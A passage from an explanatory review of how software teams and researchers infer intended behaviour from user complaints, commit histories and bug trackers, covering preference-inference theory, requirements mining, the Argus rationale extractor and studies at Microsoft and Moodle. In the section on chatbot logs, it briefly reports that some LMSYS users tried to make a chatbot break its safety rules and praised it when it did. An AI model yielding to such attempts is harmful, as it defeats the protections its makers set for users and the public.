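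Planning for the worst plausible reading can also mean missing good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their cautious robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. They expect it would be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions. A team can ask such questions while the reporter is still answering messages, but years later it may have nobody to ask.

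### Options the complainant never saw

Someone reading an old report has to guess what else the writer could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. The same shop sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

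A reader could easily misunderstand the calendar's users in this way. Suppose the calendar did have a setting for pinning events, three menus deep, and finding and using it took 1 unit of effort. The reader thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the setting would satisfy the traveller and a 0.2 chance that the traveller wants something else, such as an end to conversion for everyone. Getting what they want is worth 5 units of effort in either case, and writing takes 3, as before.

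A traveller who knew about the setting and would be happy with it would score 4 by using it and 2 by complaining. They would complain 12% of the time. A traveller who knew about it but wanted something else would complain 84% of the time. So if the reader assumes that the traveller knew, a complaint raises the chance that they want something else from 20% to 64%. But a traveller who had never heard of the setting would complain 88% of the time whether or not it would suit them, so the estimate should stay at 20%. A reader who wrongly assumes that the traveller knew will conclude that they probably rejected the setting, when it would probably have suited them.

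Freedman and colleagues measured how much such mistakes matter. They simulated people choosing routes on four small maps, and robots with incorrect models of the choice set, meaning the routes the people could have chosen. For each of five kinds of mistake, they tried 24 pairs of choice sets and measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it would have with the correct choice set.

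The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so most errors made no difference. When both choice sets included the person's best option, the average regret was also close to zero. The researchers also proved that the average is exactly zero if the person would choose the same thing from either set and errors in opposite directions are equally common.

Mistakes did more damage when the best option was one the robot wrongly thought the person had. Average regret was 0.23 if the robot had listed all the person's real options and added others, which is the error in the hidden-setting example. It rose to 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, if the robot had also left out some of the real options. The person may then have picked the less bad of two options, and if the robot doesn't know about the worse one, the choice can look like the worst available, so the robot learns the opposite of what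 the person wants.

A feedback form could cause the same reversal. Suppose an old form offered only "turn off conversion" and "close my account". A traveller who liked conversion for calls might tick "turn off conversion" to keep the calendar. If a later reader didn't know about the account option and thought the form also offered pinning and a prompt after each flight, they would conclude that the traveller particularly disliked conversion.

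Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should lean towards assuming a large choice set, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. That advice needs some care with old complaints, because a longer list may include settings and workarounds that the reporter had never heard of, or that the team added later. The simulated choice sets were also mostly random, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. It is safer to include an option when something suggests the reporter knew about it, such as a mention in the report or a prominent place in that year's version of the program.

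### What someone wants and how well they pursue it

So far the reader has assumed that people choose reasonably well, with β setting only how well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without that assumption. They split a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

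Their Theorem 1 shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. It also shows that for any planner that can produce the policy, some reward function makes it do so. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Knowing everything a person would do therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

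The risk is large in principle. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. Observing the person cannot rule out that reward function.

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. They found three absurd pairs about as simple as any pair that fits the data. A fourth pair, which reverses whatever the person really wants, is about as simple as the true one.

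| Pair | What it assumes | How it would explain the traveller's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | The planner ignores rewards and outputs the policy, and everything scores 0 | The traveller complains by reflex and doesn't care what the calendar does |
| (p_g, R_π) | The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and doing what the person actually does scores 1 while anything else scores 0 | The traveller wanted to send a complaint and is content now that it has gone |
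| (−p_g, −R_π) | The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and doing what the person actually does scores −1 while anything else scores 0 | The traveller hates complaining and does it because they always do what they like least |
| (−p, −R) | The true reward function has its sign reversed, and the planner aims for the opposite of the reward it receives | The traveller wants breakfast at 03:00 and is so bad at getting it that they ask for a repair |

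If the traveller complains by reflex or only wanted to complain, no repair would help them. If they hate complaining, the kindest response would be to remove the complaint form. If they want breakfast at 03:00, the team should leave the fault alone.

In the earlier example, writing scored 2 for a badly harmed traveller and β was 1, so the weight was exp(1 × 2). The reversed pair, where writing scores −2 and β is −1, gives the same weight, exp(−1 × −2). The chance of a complaint is 0.88 in both cases, and we couldn't tell the two readings apart however many more choices we observed.

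In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. All three absurd pairs come close to that minimum because each consists of the policy and a few short instructions. The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the true one. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help. Nor does a rule against pairs that put all the complexity in one half, since someone could use one absurd pair in some situations and another in the rest.

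These proofs assume a programming language in which the instructions are short, and they treat two pairs as equally simple if their lengths differ by no more than a small constant. If each extra bit halves a theory's probability, as in a common version of the rule, a ten-bit difference would make the shorter pair about a thousand times as probable. The theorem doesn't rule out such a gap, but it also doesn't show which pair would be shorter.

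Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it. They point out that a true account of a person would have to include the exact size of each bias, and that people disagree about what is rational, sometimes with themselves. These points show that the true pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If the way people actually plan is the shortest way to specify their behaviour, the true pair would also be among the simplest. The conjecture is plausible but less secure than the rest of the paper.

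In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so she stays in the hand. She may want to win money and believe the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe his confidence means he has the cards. These aims are exact opposites in this hand, but either would explain the call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which aim she has, provided they understood what the parts of that reasoning meant.

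Complaints can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a user asks the team to raise the number that sets how often they get reminders. They may find the reminders useful and want more, or they may dislike them and wrongly believe that the number is how many days pass between reminders. The team has to work out what the user believes before it can tell what they want.

### What readers add to the behaviour

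Observers make these distinctions all the time, and usually agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions, and that observation alone can't supply them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and is not enjoying it. A program would need to get this assumption from somewhere, even though it seems too obvious to mention.

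The blog post *Normative assumptions* tries to identify the assumptions behind judgements of bias. In a well-known experiment, people offer more for a product after hearing an unrelated high number, and almost everyone calls this a bias. The post then gives a case where the buyer changes their offer because the seller compliments or insults them. Most people would be less sure that this is a mistake, and the post considers the same change perfectly rational if the whole exchange is broadcast to the world. The behaviour is the same each time, but the judgement depends on how relevant people think the cause is to what the buyer cares about.

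Software teams make the same kind of judgement when they call something a user error. If a traveller books a breakfast without checking the time zone, one developer may see carelessness and another may see a reasonable person misled by the calendar, even though they agree on what the traveller did. Shared assumptions easily rule out absurd readings, but they help much less here, where experienced people disagree.

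Researchers can also build particular mistakes into the model and infer them together with the person's wants. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for false beliefs and temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their simulated person walks around a small town with doughnut shops and a vegetarian café. A reward d steps away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + kd) of its value, where k sets how impatient the person is. Discounting rewards this way means the person can set out for the café but change their mind when a doughnut is close.

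In one test, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, taking a longer route that avoided the nearest doughnut shop. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café, because the detour made sense only if they were avoiding the shop. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% (plus or minus 7 points) also thought the person preferred the café, which is weak evidence that most people would agree. In another test, people who did not know what the walker believed offered several explanations, including that the walker did not know a nearer doughnut shop was open. The model and the people gave their highest scores to the same three explanations.

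Models like these could help interpret complaints. If a user dismisses the calendar's offer to set up travel times on ten trips and then complains that an event has moved, they don't seem to want the feature, judging by their actions alone. But a model that includes impatience can represent a user who wants the feature and keeps putting off a dull task whose benefit comes later, and one that includes false beliefs can represent a user who thought the calendar was already set up. Gorman and Armstrong describe a similar problem in a search service. Some clicks came from people who were struggling to find what they needed, and a system that maximised clicks would have given them more of the same trouble.

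This approach doesn't get around Theorem 1, because it adds its own normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues allowed their simulated people to be ignorant, impatient or erratic, but not to pursue the opposite of what they want. That rules out the reversed pair before the model is given any data. They also used human judgement as the standard of success. Both choices are reasonable, but a kind of error left out of the model will still distort the inferred wants.

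Users also give reasons. A traveller may write, "I missed a meeting because my event moved, and I need it to stay at 09:00." This statement alone doesn't settle what they want. A policy covers everything a person does, including what they write, so Theorem 1 applies to stated reasons as much as to clicks. *Normative assumptions* adds that people sometimes lie or misjudge themselves, and that asking others to label the unreliable statements only produces more statements to interpret.

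That reply is correct, but it gives readers little reason to distrust an ordinary report. They only have to assume that people usually use words in their normal sense and usually mean them. If so, the traveller isn't indifferent, isn't satisfied merely to have complained, and doesn't want the event at 03:00. Behaviour alone can't prove this assumption, but anyone who understands the report as English has already made most of it. The theorem is a much more serious obstacle for a machine that has to learn what people want from their actions without such an assumption.

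The reasons users give can still be wrong in more ordinary ways. Users exaggerate to get attention, blame the wrong component and ask for remedies they would dislike. A team can check many of these points by reproducing the fault or reading the logs, which is usually a better use of its time than worrying that the user secretly wants the opposite.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) draws the stronger conclusion that having certain preferences is not a fact about a person but an interpretation that someone else chooses to adopt. Armstrong was replying to a commenter who had suggested that simplicity might still distinguish a real person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who incompetently pursues a bad one. Theorem 1 doesn't establish Armstrong's conclusion, since there can be facts that behaviour alone doesn't reveal. Examining Alice's reasoning might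 reveal her aim even though her call did not.

However, a person may have no definite preference on points they have never considered. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the assumption that people approximately maximise a reward function, and argues that they construct preferences instead of simply having them. The traveller surely wanted a solitary breakfast to stay at 09:00, but may never have considered whether a breakfast with a colleague dialling in from Berlin should stay there too. The team could not learn this from even a perfect reading of the complaint, and if they asked, the traveller might form a view only while replying.

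## Extracting requirements and reasons from text

A popular app can receive thousands of comments a day, too many for anyone to weigh each one as carefully as the traveller's breakfast. In requirements mining, a program does the first reading. Maalej and colleagues describe the usual method as a pipeline, in which each step works on the output of the one before. Six invented reports about the calendar illustrate how it works.

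| Report | Text |
|---|---|
| Angry app review, one star | Rubbish since the update. My NY breakfast is at 3 am!! |
| Sarcastic app review, one star | Great, breakfast at three in the morning. Just what I needed. |
| Support email | I typed 09:00 in Berlin and the event said 03:00 when I landed in New York. Android, version 5.2. |
| Forum post | I love seeing calls in my own time. Could I pin my other events so they stay put? |
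| Short app review, five stars | good good good |
| Tracker entry | Event times shift after the device changes time zone |

The team starts by collecting the texts, along with any dates, star ratings and version numbers. Dates and versions matter because a complaint about version 5.2 may concern a rule the team dropped in version 6.

The program then filters out reviews such as "good good good", which give a developer nothing to act on, and hides personal details in the rest. Many programs also simplify the wording, such as by cutting "running" to "run" and removing very common words. Maalej and colleagues advise caution when doing this to short texts, where losing a "not" can change the meaning. Fake reviews are harder to remove. Martens and Maalej found that standard classifiers sorted many of them as ordinary bug reports and feature requests. Fake and genuine reviews differ little in wording,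 so a filter also needs information about the people who posted them.

The program then classifies what remains as defects, requests or praise. The email and the angry review go under defects. The forum post contains both praise and a request, so the program must allow more than one label. A program that uses only the words may label the sarcastic review as praise, though its one-star rating suggests a complaint. The email may not describe a defect, depending on the sense of "intended behaviour", because the calendar did what its help page described. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, so they reproduce those people's understanding of "defect".

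To group reports on the same subject, a language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The two breakfast reviews and the email would probably land in one group. The forum post mentions neither breakfast nor travel and might end up elsewhere, even if its writer has the same problem. Maalej and colleagues report that some groups make sense and others don't, so an analyst has to check them and repeat the grouping.

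Few reviews and forum posts link to the tracker, so the program also uses embeddings to match them with existing entries. Suppose the tracker entry has a similarity of 0.8 with the email, 0.6 with the angry review and 0.6 with an unrelated review about an alarm that went off late. A threshold of 0.7 would exclude the angry review, while 0.5 would include both it and the unrelated one.

Finally, the program summarises each group, either by picking out a typical sentence or by writing a new one. Maalej and colleagues cite a test by Wei and colleagues in which sentences written by language models made better summaries than sentences picked from the reviews. But a new sentence can add something the reports don't contain. If users report that event times change when they travel, the summary "Users want to turn off time conversion" adds a remedy that none of them asked for, and a manager who reads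 only the summary can't tell that it was added.

Losses also build up from step to step. If filtering, classifying, grouping and linking each keep 90% of the relevant reports, and their mistakes are independent, only about 66% (0.9⁴) reach the summary.

### What a million reviews contained

In *User Feedback in the AppStore* (2013), Pagano and Maalej reported on 1,126,453 reviews of 1,100 popular apps from Apple's store. They used the full set only to study properties a computer can measure, such as length and date. Half the reviews had 61 characters or fewer, only 46% came with a version number, and most arrived in the first few days after a release.

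To learn what people wrote about, two researchers read a sample of 1,100 reviews, with equal numbers from each category of app. They found something related to requirements in 340 of them (31%). They defined requirements broadly, and the most common topic was a shortcoming, meaning any particular thing the user disliked, which appeared in 13% of the sample. Bug reports appeared in 10% and requests for a missing feature in only 7%. The share among all million reviews could be different, because the sample gave medical apps as much weight as games, which had nearly four times as many reviews.

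Negative reviews rarely described what the user had been doing, which developers often need to know to reproduce a fault. Users also complained frequently when an app changed or dropped a feature, which Pagano and Maalej took as a sign that people had got used to working in a certain way. Such complaints are evidence of intended behaviour, in the sense of behaviour that users rely on, even if the reviewer never explains what the app should do.

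Later researchers trained classifiers to find the useful reviews. They usually report recall, the share of relevant items that the classifier finds, and precision, the share of the items it picks that are relevant. A third score, F1, combines the two and is high only if both are high. Maalej and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, sorted 6,000 English reviews into three types with an F1 above 0.85.

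K C, Slavin and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Automated Use Case Component Extraction from Scenarios using ChatGPT*, write that studies of requirements in app reviews are difficult to replicate, with recall as low as 0.34. A program with that recall misses about two thirds of what it should find. Their background section takes the figure from an earlier study without describing the method or the reviews. Because it is the lowest value, it doesn't show how well replications usually perform. It also doesn't contradict the GPT-3.5 result, since sorting reviews into three broad types is probably easier than extracting the particular things that users want.

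K C and colleagues asked users directly. They collected 50 descriptions by paying people $4 to explain, in at least 150 words, what they wanted to do on one screen of an app and how they did it. These descriptions include the user's goal, which a 61-character review usually leaves out. But the writers were paid volunteers, who may not have had a problem worth reporting.

### Where the reasons for a change turn up

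Text mining can also help to recover why developers changed something. Sun and colleagues looked for nine components of rationale in the history of 63 commits and found seven. They found far more goals than needs or rejected alternatives. The other four components were the alternative the developers chose (in 4 commits), evidence that the change worked (2), side effects (2) and how mature the change was (1). The researchers found nothing about constraints or dependencies.

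Their annotators read 2,602 relevant sentences and found rationale in 253, or about one in ten. The three main components turned up in different places:

| Sentences about | Commit messages | Pull requests | Tracker entries | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 68 | 61 | 7 | 10 |
| Need | 14 | 28 | 39 | 5 |
| Rejected alternatives | 0 | 5 | 12 | 3 |

Commit messages usually include the purpose of a change but often leave out why anyone needed it. For 24 of the 34 commits with a stated need, the need appeared only outside the commit message.

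One of these is the commit that dropped ALPN from OkHttp, a library that Java and Android programs use to exchange data over the web. ALPN lets a program tell a server which protocols it can use, and the developers dropped it because of a fault in Android. Their reason could stop applying once most phones had a repaired version of Android, but a reader with only the commit message might conclude that they no longer wanted ALPN.

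### Argus and its two scores

Sun and colleagues built a program called Argus to automate this kind of search. Given a commit, Argus gathers the linked texts and has a language model label each sentence as a goal, a need, a rejected alternative or none of these. It runs the labelling three times and keeps the labels that a sentence receives in at least two runs. The model then summarises the labelled sentences. The researchers developed Argus on 13 of the commits and tested it on the other 50.

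| Component | Labels from Argus | Correct labels | Precision | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 137 | 105 | 76.6% | 5 | 95.5% |
| Need | 130 | 51 | 39.2% | 5 | 91.1% |
| Rejected alternatives | 52 | 8 | 15.4% | 2 | 80.0% |
| All three | 319 | 164 | 51.4% | 12 | 93.2% |

A label counts as correct if the annotators gave the sentence the same label. Argus's recall is 93.2%, so a reader can be fairly confident that it has not overlooked a reason in the texts it gathered. If it finds no sentence stating a need for a change, those texts probably don't contain one. Its precision is 51.4%, so nearly half its labels are wrong, and a reader has to check each one against the original sentence. For rejected alternatives, about five labels in six are wrong, and the recall figure is based on only ten sentences.

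Some of these errors could seriously mislead a reader. In the Spring Boot project, Argus labelled an option as a rejected alternative when the developers had adopted it. In the ALPN discussion, it gave the same label to a suggested workaround, although the next sentence showed that the affected app already used it.

Wrong labels can also produce reasons that nobody gave. The annotators found no stated need for 25 of the test commits, but Argus generated one for 9 of them. An invented reason may be worse for newcomers than a missing one, because they are less likely to keep looking.

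The scores depend on the model and its instructions. Argus used OpenAI's o4-mini. With the same instructions, the newer GPT-5.2 had the same recall, but precision fell to 42.3%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached only 29.4%. Instructions adapted for GPT-5.2 raised its precision to 52.4%. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may read reasons into sentences that don't state any. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores are more useful for predicting what kinds of error a current model would make than how often it would make them.

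Twelve programmers also rated Argus's summaries of 18 commits. They found the summary helpful in 29 of 35 ratings and thought it would save effort in 30. Sun and colleagues did not time the programmers, test their understanding or compare them with people who had no summaries, so the ratings show only that the programmers liked what they read. Three programmers wanted to see where the summaries came from. Showing the sources would make Argus's low precision easier to tolerate.

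### Reasons in commit messages alone

Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2025), in *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software*, searched only commit messages. They developed their method on Linux, whose contributors are expected to explain their changes, so relying on commit messages seems more reasonable there than in the ALPN example. They used the part of the kernel that stops a task when the computer runs out of memory. Its commit messages usually have five to ten sentences, while those in Sun and colleagues' sample averaged 1.7 sentences. In 404 of the Linux messages, annotators had found 774 sentences that contained both a decision and a reason. The best place to look for reasons therefore depends on how a project's contributors document their changes.

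Dhaouadi and colleagues first tried software that tags grammatical roles such as cause and purpose. All 774 test sentences contained a reason. At best, the software found one in 28% of them (its recall), or 41% when the researchers also counted phrases about how something happens. One sentence it missed proposed removing some code, "which will make the code easier to read". A person easily recognises this as a reason, but it has no "because" or "in order to". The researchers then used a language model to separate decisions from reasons.

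Their aim also differed from that of Argus. They wanted to store each decision with its reason and find past decisions that contradict one another, so that contributors could spot a conflict before proposing a change. Before changing a project, coding agents can also search its history. The method works only on sentences that contain both a decision and its reason, so it could not have recovered OkHttp's reason for dropping ALPN.

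### Agreement with annotators

Most of these scores measure agreement with annotators, who label the texts afterwards. The people who wrote a complaint or changed the code might have labelled the texts differently.

Annotators often disagree at first and then write rules for the difficult cases. In Sun and colleagues' study, agreement on the components rose from 0.58 to 0.79 over six rounds, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. K C and colleagues' annotators decided, for example, that a user's goal was most likely to be in the first or second sentence. Rules like this make labels more consistent, but two people can follow the same rule and both misunderstand the writer. If a traveller writes "stop converting my times", two annotators may agree that this is a request to remove the conversion, when the traveller only wanted breakfast to stay at 09:00. A classifier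 trained on their labels may then learn the same mistake.

Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time about whether a writer wants the conversion removed, and a classifier agrees with the annotators 90% of the time. The researchers would report 90% accuracy. If the classifier's disagreements are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes, it is right about the writer only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The true figure could be as low as 70%, if every disagreement is on a case the annotators got right, or as high as 90%, if every disagreement is on a case they got wrong.

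Some of a program's apparent errors may also be annotation mistakes. In the ALPN discussion, a user mentioned going back to an older version of OkHttp and using it for a while without trouble. The annotators counted this as a rejected alternative, and Argus lost marks for missing it. It is debatable whether the developers ever considered this workaround as an option.

This matters less for the goal of a commit, because annotators can check it against the code and will probably agree with the developer. They cannot check in the same way why the developer thought the change was needed, or what a user had in mind. A stronger test would be to ask the person who made the change or filed the report whether the summary is right. Sun and colleagues' twelve programmers could not judge the summaries this way because they were unfamiliar with the changes.

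### Complaints inside chatbot logs

Researchers can also test whether complaints are useful by checking whether training on them improves a model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) did this with two collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. Users rarely praised an answer, but they often corrected it, rephrased their request or asked for something missing, such as a label on a chart's axis. Such messages are hard to find automatically, and in conversations fully labelled by the researchers, GPT-4o-mini found only 35.9% of the feedback.

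Praise did not reliably indicate a good answer. The requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many came from people who were trying to get the chatbot to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. Their praise showed what they wanted, but it was little evidence of what the chatbot's makers intended.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. For the first set, it received only the request. For the second, it also received the rejected answer and the complaint. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set. GPT-4 scored the trained models on the 80 short questions in MT-Bench and on 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench.

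| Logs and model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints improved three of the four scores on the short questions and barely changed the fourth. It lowered all four scores on the harder questions by 4 to 20 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests may already be clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the stated requests less closely, but they did not test this explanation.

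A complaint may also concern only one answer to one person. Someone who asks for more detail about a recipe may not want longer answers to everything. The smaller models learned from the original request and the improved answer but didn't see the complaint that explained the difference, so they could easily have learned a general habit from one person's wish. A calendar team would make the same mistake if it turned one traveller's remedy into a rule for everybody.

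GPT-4's marks also stand in for the opinions of the people who complained. In a separate comparison on the LMSYS complaints, an automatic scorer rated the answer written with the complaint higher than the one written without it only 48% of the time, even when its scoring criteria included the complaint. The new answers may have failed to address the complaints, or the scorer may have failed to credit them for doing so. The users never saw the new answers, so they couldn't say whether their complaints had been addressed.

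## What is lost when conversations become tracker entries

Requirements mining can only find what somebody wrote down, and that person is often not the one who had the problem. Suppose the traveller posts in the calendar's forum, "My breakfast moved to three in the morning. I want it to stay at nine." A volunteer enters this in the tracker as "Disable automatic time zone conversion for calendar events". The team discusses it briefly in a meeting, where someone points out that office users need the conversion, and then closes the entry as "won't fix". Anyone who reads the tracker later will find a request the traveller never made, with no explanation of why the team refused it.

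### Ten bugs at Microsoft

In *The Secret Life of Bugs*, Aranda and Venolia (2009) traced ten closed bugs in three Microsoft product divisions to see how much of a bug's history its tracker entry holds. They picked nine at random from bugs closed in the previous two weeks and asked a support engineer for a tenth that a customer had reported. They started from each entry, interviewed the people who had last worked on the bug, and followed up the colleagues, emails and documents those people mentioned until they reached the beginning of its history. They spoke to 26 people in all.

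The tracker entries were wrong or misleading in seven of the ten cases and incomplete in all ten. Emails, meeting requests and specifications supplied some of the missing information, but in nine cases the electronic records as a whole still lacked important details.

For each bug, Aranda and Venolia kept four versions of the history, each drawing on more evidence than the one before. The last column excludes three bugs because they were much larger than the rest.

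| Level | Evidence | Events found, all ten bugs | Events found, seven smaller bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program reads the tracker entry | 103 | 56 |
| 2 | A program also reads emails and other stored files | 315 | 107 |
| 3 | A person reads all of this and works out the connections | 519 | 113 |
| 4 | The people involved also explain what happened | 617 | 118 |

At level 3, a person might read a note that a fix will not solve another group's speed problem, which will get its own entry. They can guess that the two groups talked, look up the other group's members, and find their emails and the new entry. In 2009 no program could do this well. Language models like the one in Argus can now do some of it, but level 4 still depends on finding the people and asking them while they remember.

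For the seven smaller bugs, the interviews added only five events to those a careful reader had already found. They were mainly useful for explaining the events. Aranda and Venolia found "why" questions the hardest to answer from files, and the answers often made sense of the whole history.

Careful reading of the files could also give the wrong number of people involved. In case C8, a reader counted fifteen people, but interviews reduced the count to nine. In case C5, a reader counted two, and interviews raised the count to five.

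### A wrong label and a missing reason

C8 was a bug report from Microsoft staff who were using the company's own software. It was open for two days and was closed as "Won't Fix" when it should have been closed as "By Design". An engineer who trusted the label could conclude that the team considered the behaviour a fault but chose not to fix it. If that engineer later had time, they might "fix" it and remove something the designers intended.

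In Aranda and Venolia's case C5, a user of a pre-release version reported an installation problem, and the team closed the report as "By Design". The researchers did not dispute the label, but the entry had no link to a specification that could support it. The team was in a "bug bash", an intensive hunt for bugs, and held daily face-to-face triage meetings where most bugs got a minute of discussion or less. The researchers learned why the team had decided against a fix only from interviews, so nobody reading the entry could have judged whether the reason was good.

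Even an entry's existence and date can mislead a reader. The tester who filed case C9 suspected that the failure was a false alarm, so her report was weak evidence that she thought the program was wrong. In case C7, people resolved the bug before anyone created an entry for it, so a reader who took the entry's date as the start of the discussion would have looked for the reasons in the wrong week.

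### What staff said about their own entries

Aranda and Venolia then sent a survey to 1,500 randomly chosen developers, testers and program managers at Microsoft, and 110 replied. Each respondent looked up the last closed bug they had played a main part in resolving, and re-read its entry and any emails about it. They found these faults:

- The resolution, such as "fixed" or "by design", was wrong in 10% of entries.
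- The steps for reproducing the bug were incomplete, inaccurate or missing in 18%.
- The root cause was incomplete, inaccurate or missing in 26%.
- The account of what people did to correct the bug was incomplete, inaccurate or missing in 35%.
- Among bugs that someone had fixed by changing code, 23% of entries had no link to the change.

The finding that one entry in ten had a wrong resolution agrees with the finding that entries were misleading in seven cases out of ten, as far as such small numbers allow. The seven include any kind of error, such as naming an owner who had done no work on the bug, and C8 was the only one of the ten cases with a wrong resolution.

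With about 100 answers, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 17%, assuming respondents were typical. They may not have been, since 93% of those invited did not reply. Respondents probably also missed some omissions. Half of them counted four or fewer people as directly involved in their bug, but three of the ten bugs that Aranda and Venolia traced had involved more than fifteen.

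The study was about how people coordinate their work, and an entry can omit half the people involved and still state correctly what the program should do. The rates of wrong resolutions and missing causes therefore matter more for inferring intended behaviour than the counts of events and people. The study's broader lesson has influenced how some people judge research on these records. Wilson (2021), in a review also titled *The Secret Life of Bugs*, reports first checking whether the researchers behind a data-mining paper have thought about what their data did not capture.

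Practitioners still describe similar losses. In the interviews by Montgomery and colleagues, 18 of 26 people mentioned missing or inaccurate information in their trackers, and 10 mentioned systems that were not connected. One said information stayed in the team's chat tool and never reached the ticket. People who were unsure what a field meant tended to skip it or enter something wrong. Two interviewees also knew of small fixes that had taken several hours to document properly.

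### From forum to tracker at Moodle

At Microsoft, much of the missing material was talk that nobody had written down. Moodle, an open-source program for running online courses, has public forums where users and developers discuss it in writing. Under its instructions, people with a feature idea should discuss it in a forum before filing a request in the tracker, a separate system with its own login.

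In *From Community Forums to Issue Trackers*, K C and Bokaei Hosseini (2026) collected 204,289 forum posts and all 23,169 feature requests and improvements filed in Moodle's tracker since 2002. Only 818 of the tracker requests (3.5%) had descriptions with a working link to a forum discussion. Of those links, 436 led to a post the researchers had classed as a feature request.

Developers wrote 52.8% of the tracker requests, whereas users wrote 94% of all forum posts, including calls for help. In a sample of 24,070 posts, GPT-4o classed about one in five as a feature request, and a researcher who checked 1,528 of its decisions agreed with 95% of them. Since that share is much larger than the 6% of posts that users didn't write, users probably wrote most of the forum's feature requests too.

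The forum post and the tracker entry had the same author name in only 230 of the 818 linked pairs, so in up to 72% of cases someone other than the forum poster put the wish into the tracker. About 2.6% of developers' requests included a link, compared with 4.6% of everyone else's.

The wording changed on the way. K C and Bokaei Hosseini scored each text with the Flesch reading ease formula, which gives higher scores to easier texts:

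score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Linked entries averaged 40.9 for readability and the posts behind them 59.0. A randomly chosen post would be easier to read than a randomly chosen entry about 81% of the time. GPT-4o also rated the entries as needing more technical knowledge to understand, at an average of 3.24 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 2.77 for the posts. The lengths were similar, at about 153 words for an entry and 168 for a post, so people seem to have rephrased the posts more than they shortened them.

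A drop in the score is a sign of rewording, but it doesn't show whether the new wording still expresses what the user wanted. The traveller's two sentences about breakfast score 103, and "Disable automatic time zone conversion for calendar events" scores 8. "Turn off time zones" would score 118 and misstate the traveller's wish just as badly. Some rewording is useful, because a developer needs to know which part of the program to change.

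The researchers interviewed eight developers about where requests came from. Seven watched the tracker and six heard directly from stakeholders, but only one monitored the forums. Most of the others would therefore see a forum request only after someone had passed it on. Seven said that requests usually reached them as a general aim with few details. One described checking that they had understood an idea, then considering whether they could generalise it to suit other people's ways of working. Generalising is sensible design, but the tracker entry may then describe the general feature and leave out the specific problem that prompted it. Three developers said they didn't ask requesters for more information.

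The eight users interviewed disagreed about who carries a request from the forum to the developers. Some said moderators, some said they did it themselves, and three did not know or thought that nobody did. Seven relied on automatic notifications to learn what had happened to a request. If somebody else files the tracker entry, the original poster may never get those notifications and may have no chance to say that the entry misstates what they wanted.

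Several of these figures are less certain than they look. The researchers identified developers in the tracker by matching names against a list of 1,200 people credited with work on Moodle's code. This method can misclassify people who share a name or who use different names in the two systems. In the forums, the researchers relied on the badges beside people's names and treated anyone without a badge as a user. A teacher who had once contributed a small fix could count as a developer in the tracker and a user in the forum, so the two shares are not strictly comparable.

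The count of links is probably too low, because it covered only the descriptions of entries and missed links added in comments. The search also accepted only addresses beginning with "https", which would exclude older links written with "http". The interviews included few of Moodle's core staff, who might have described a more orderly process. The findings also come from a single project with an unusual mix of teachers, administrators and programmers, and its plug-in developers often work on GitHub instead.

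### Which fixes keep a link to their report

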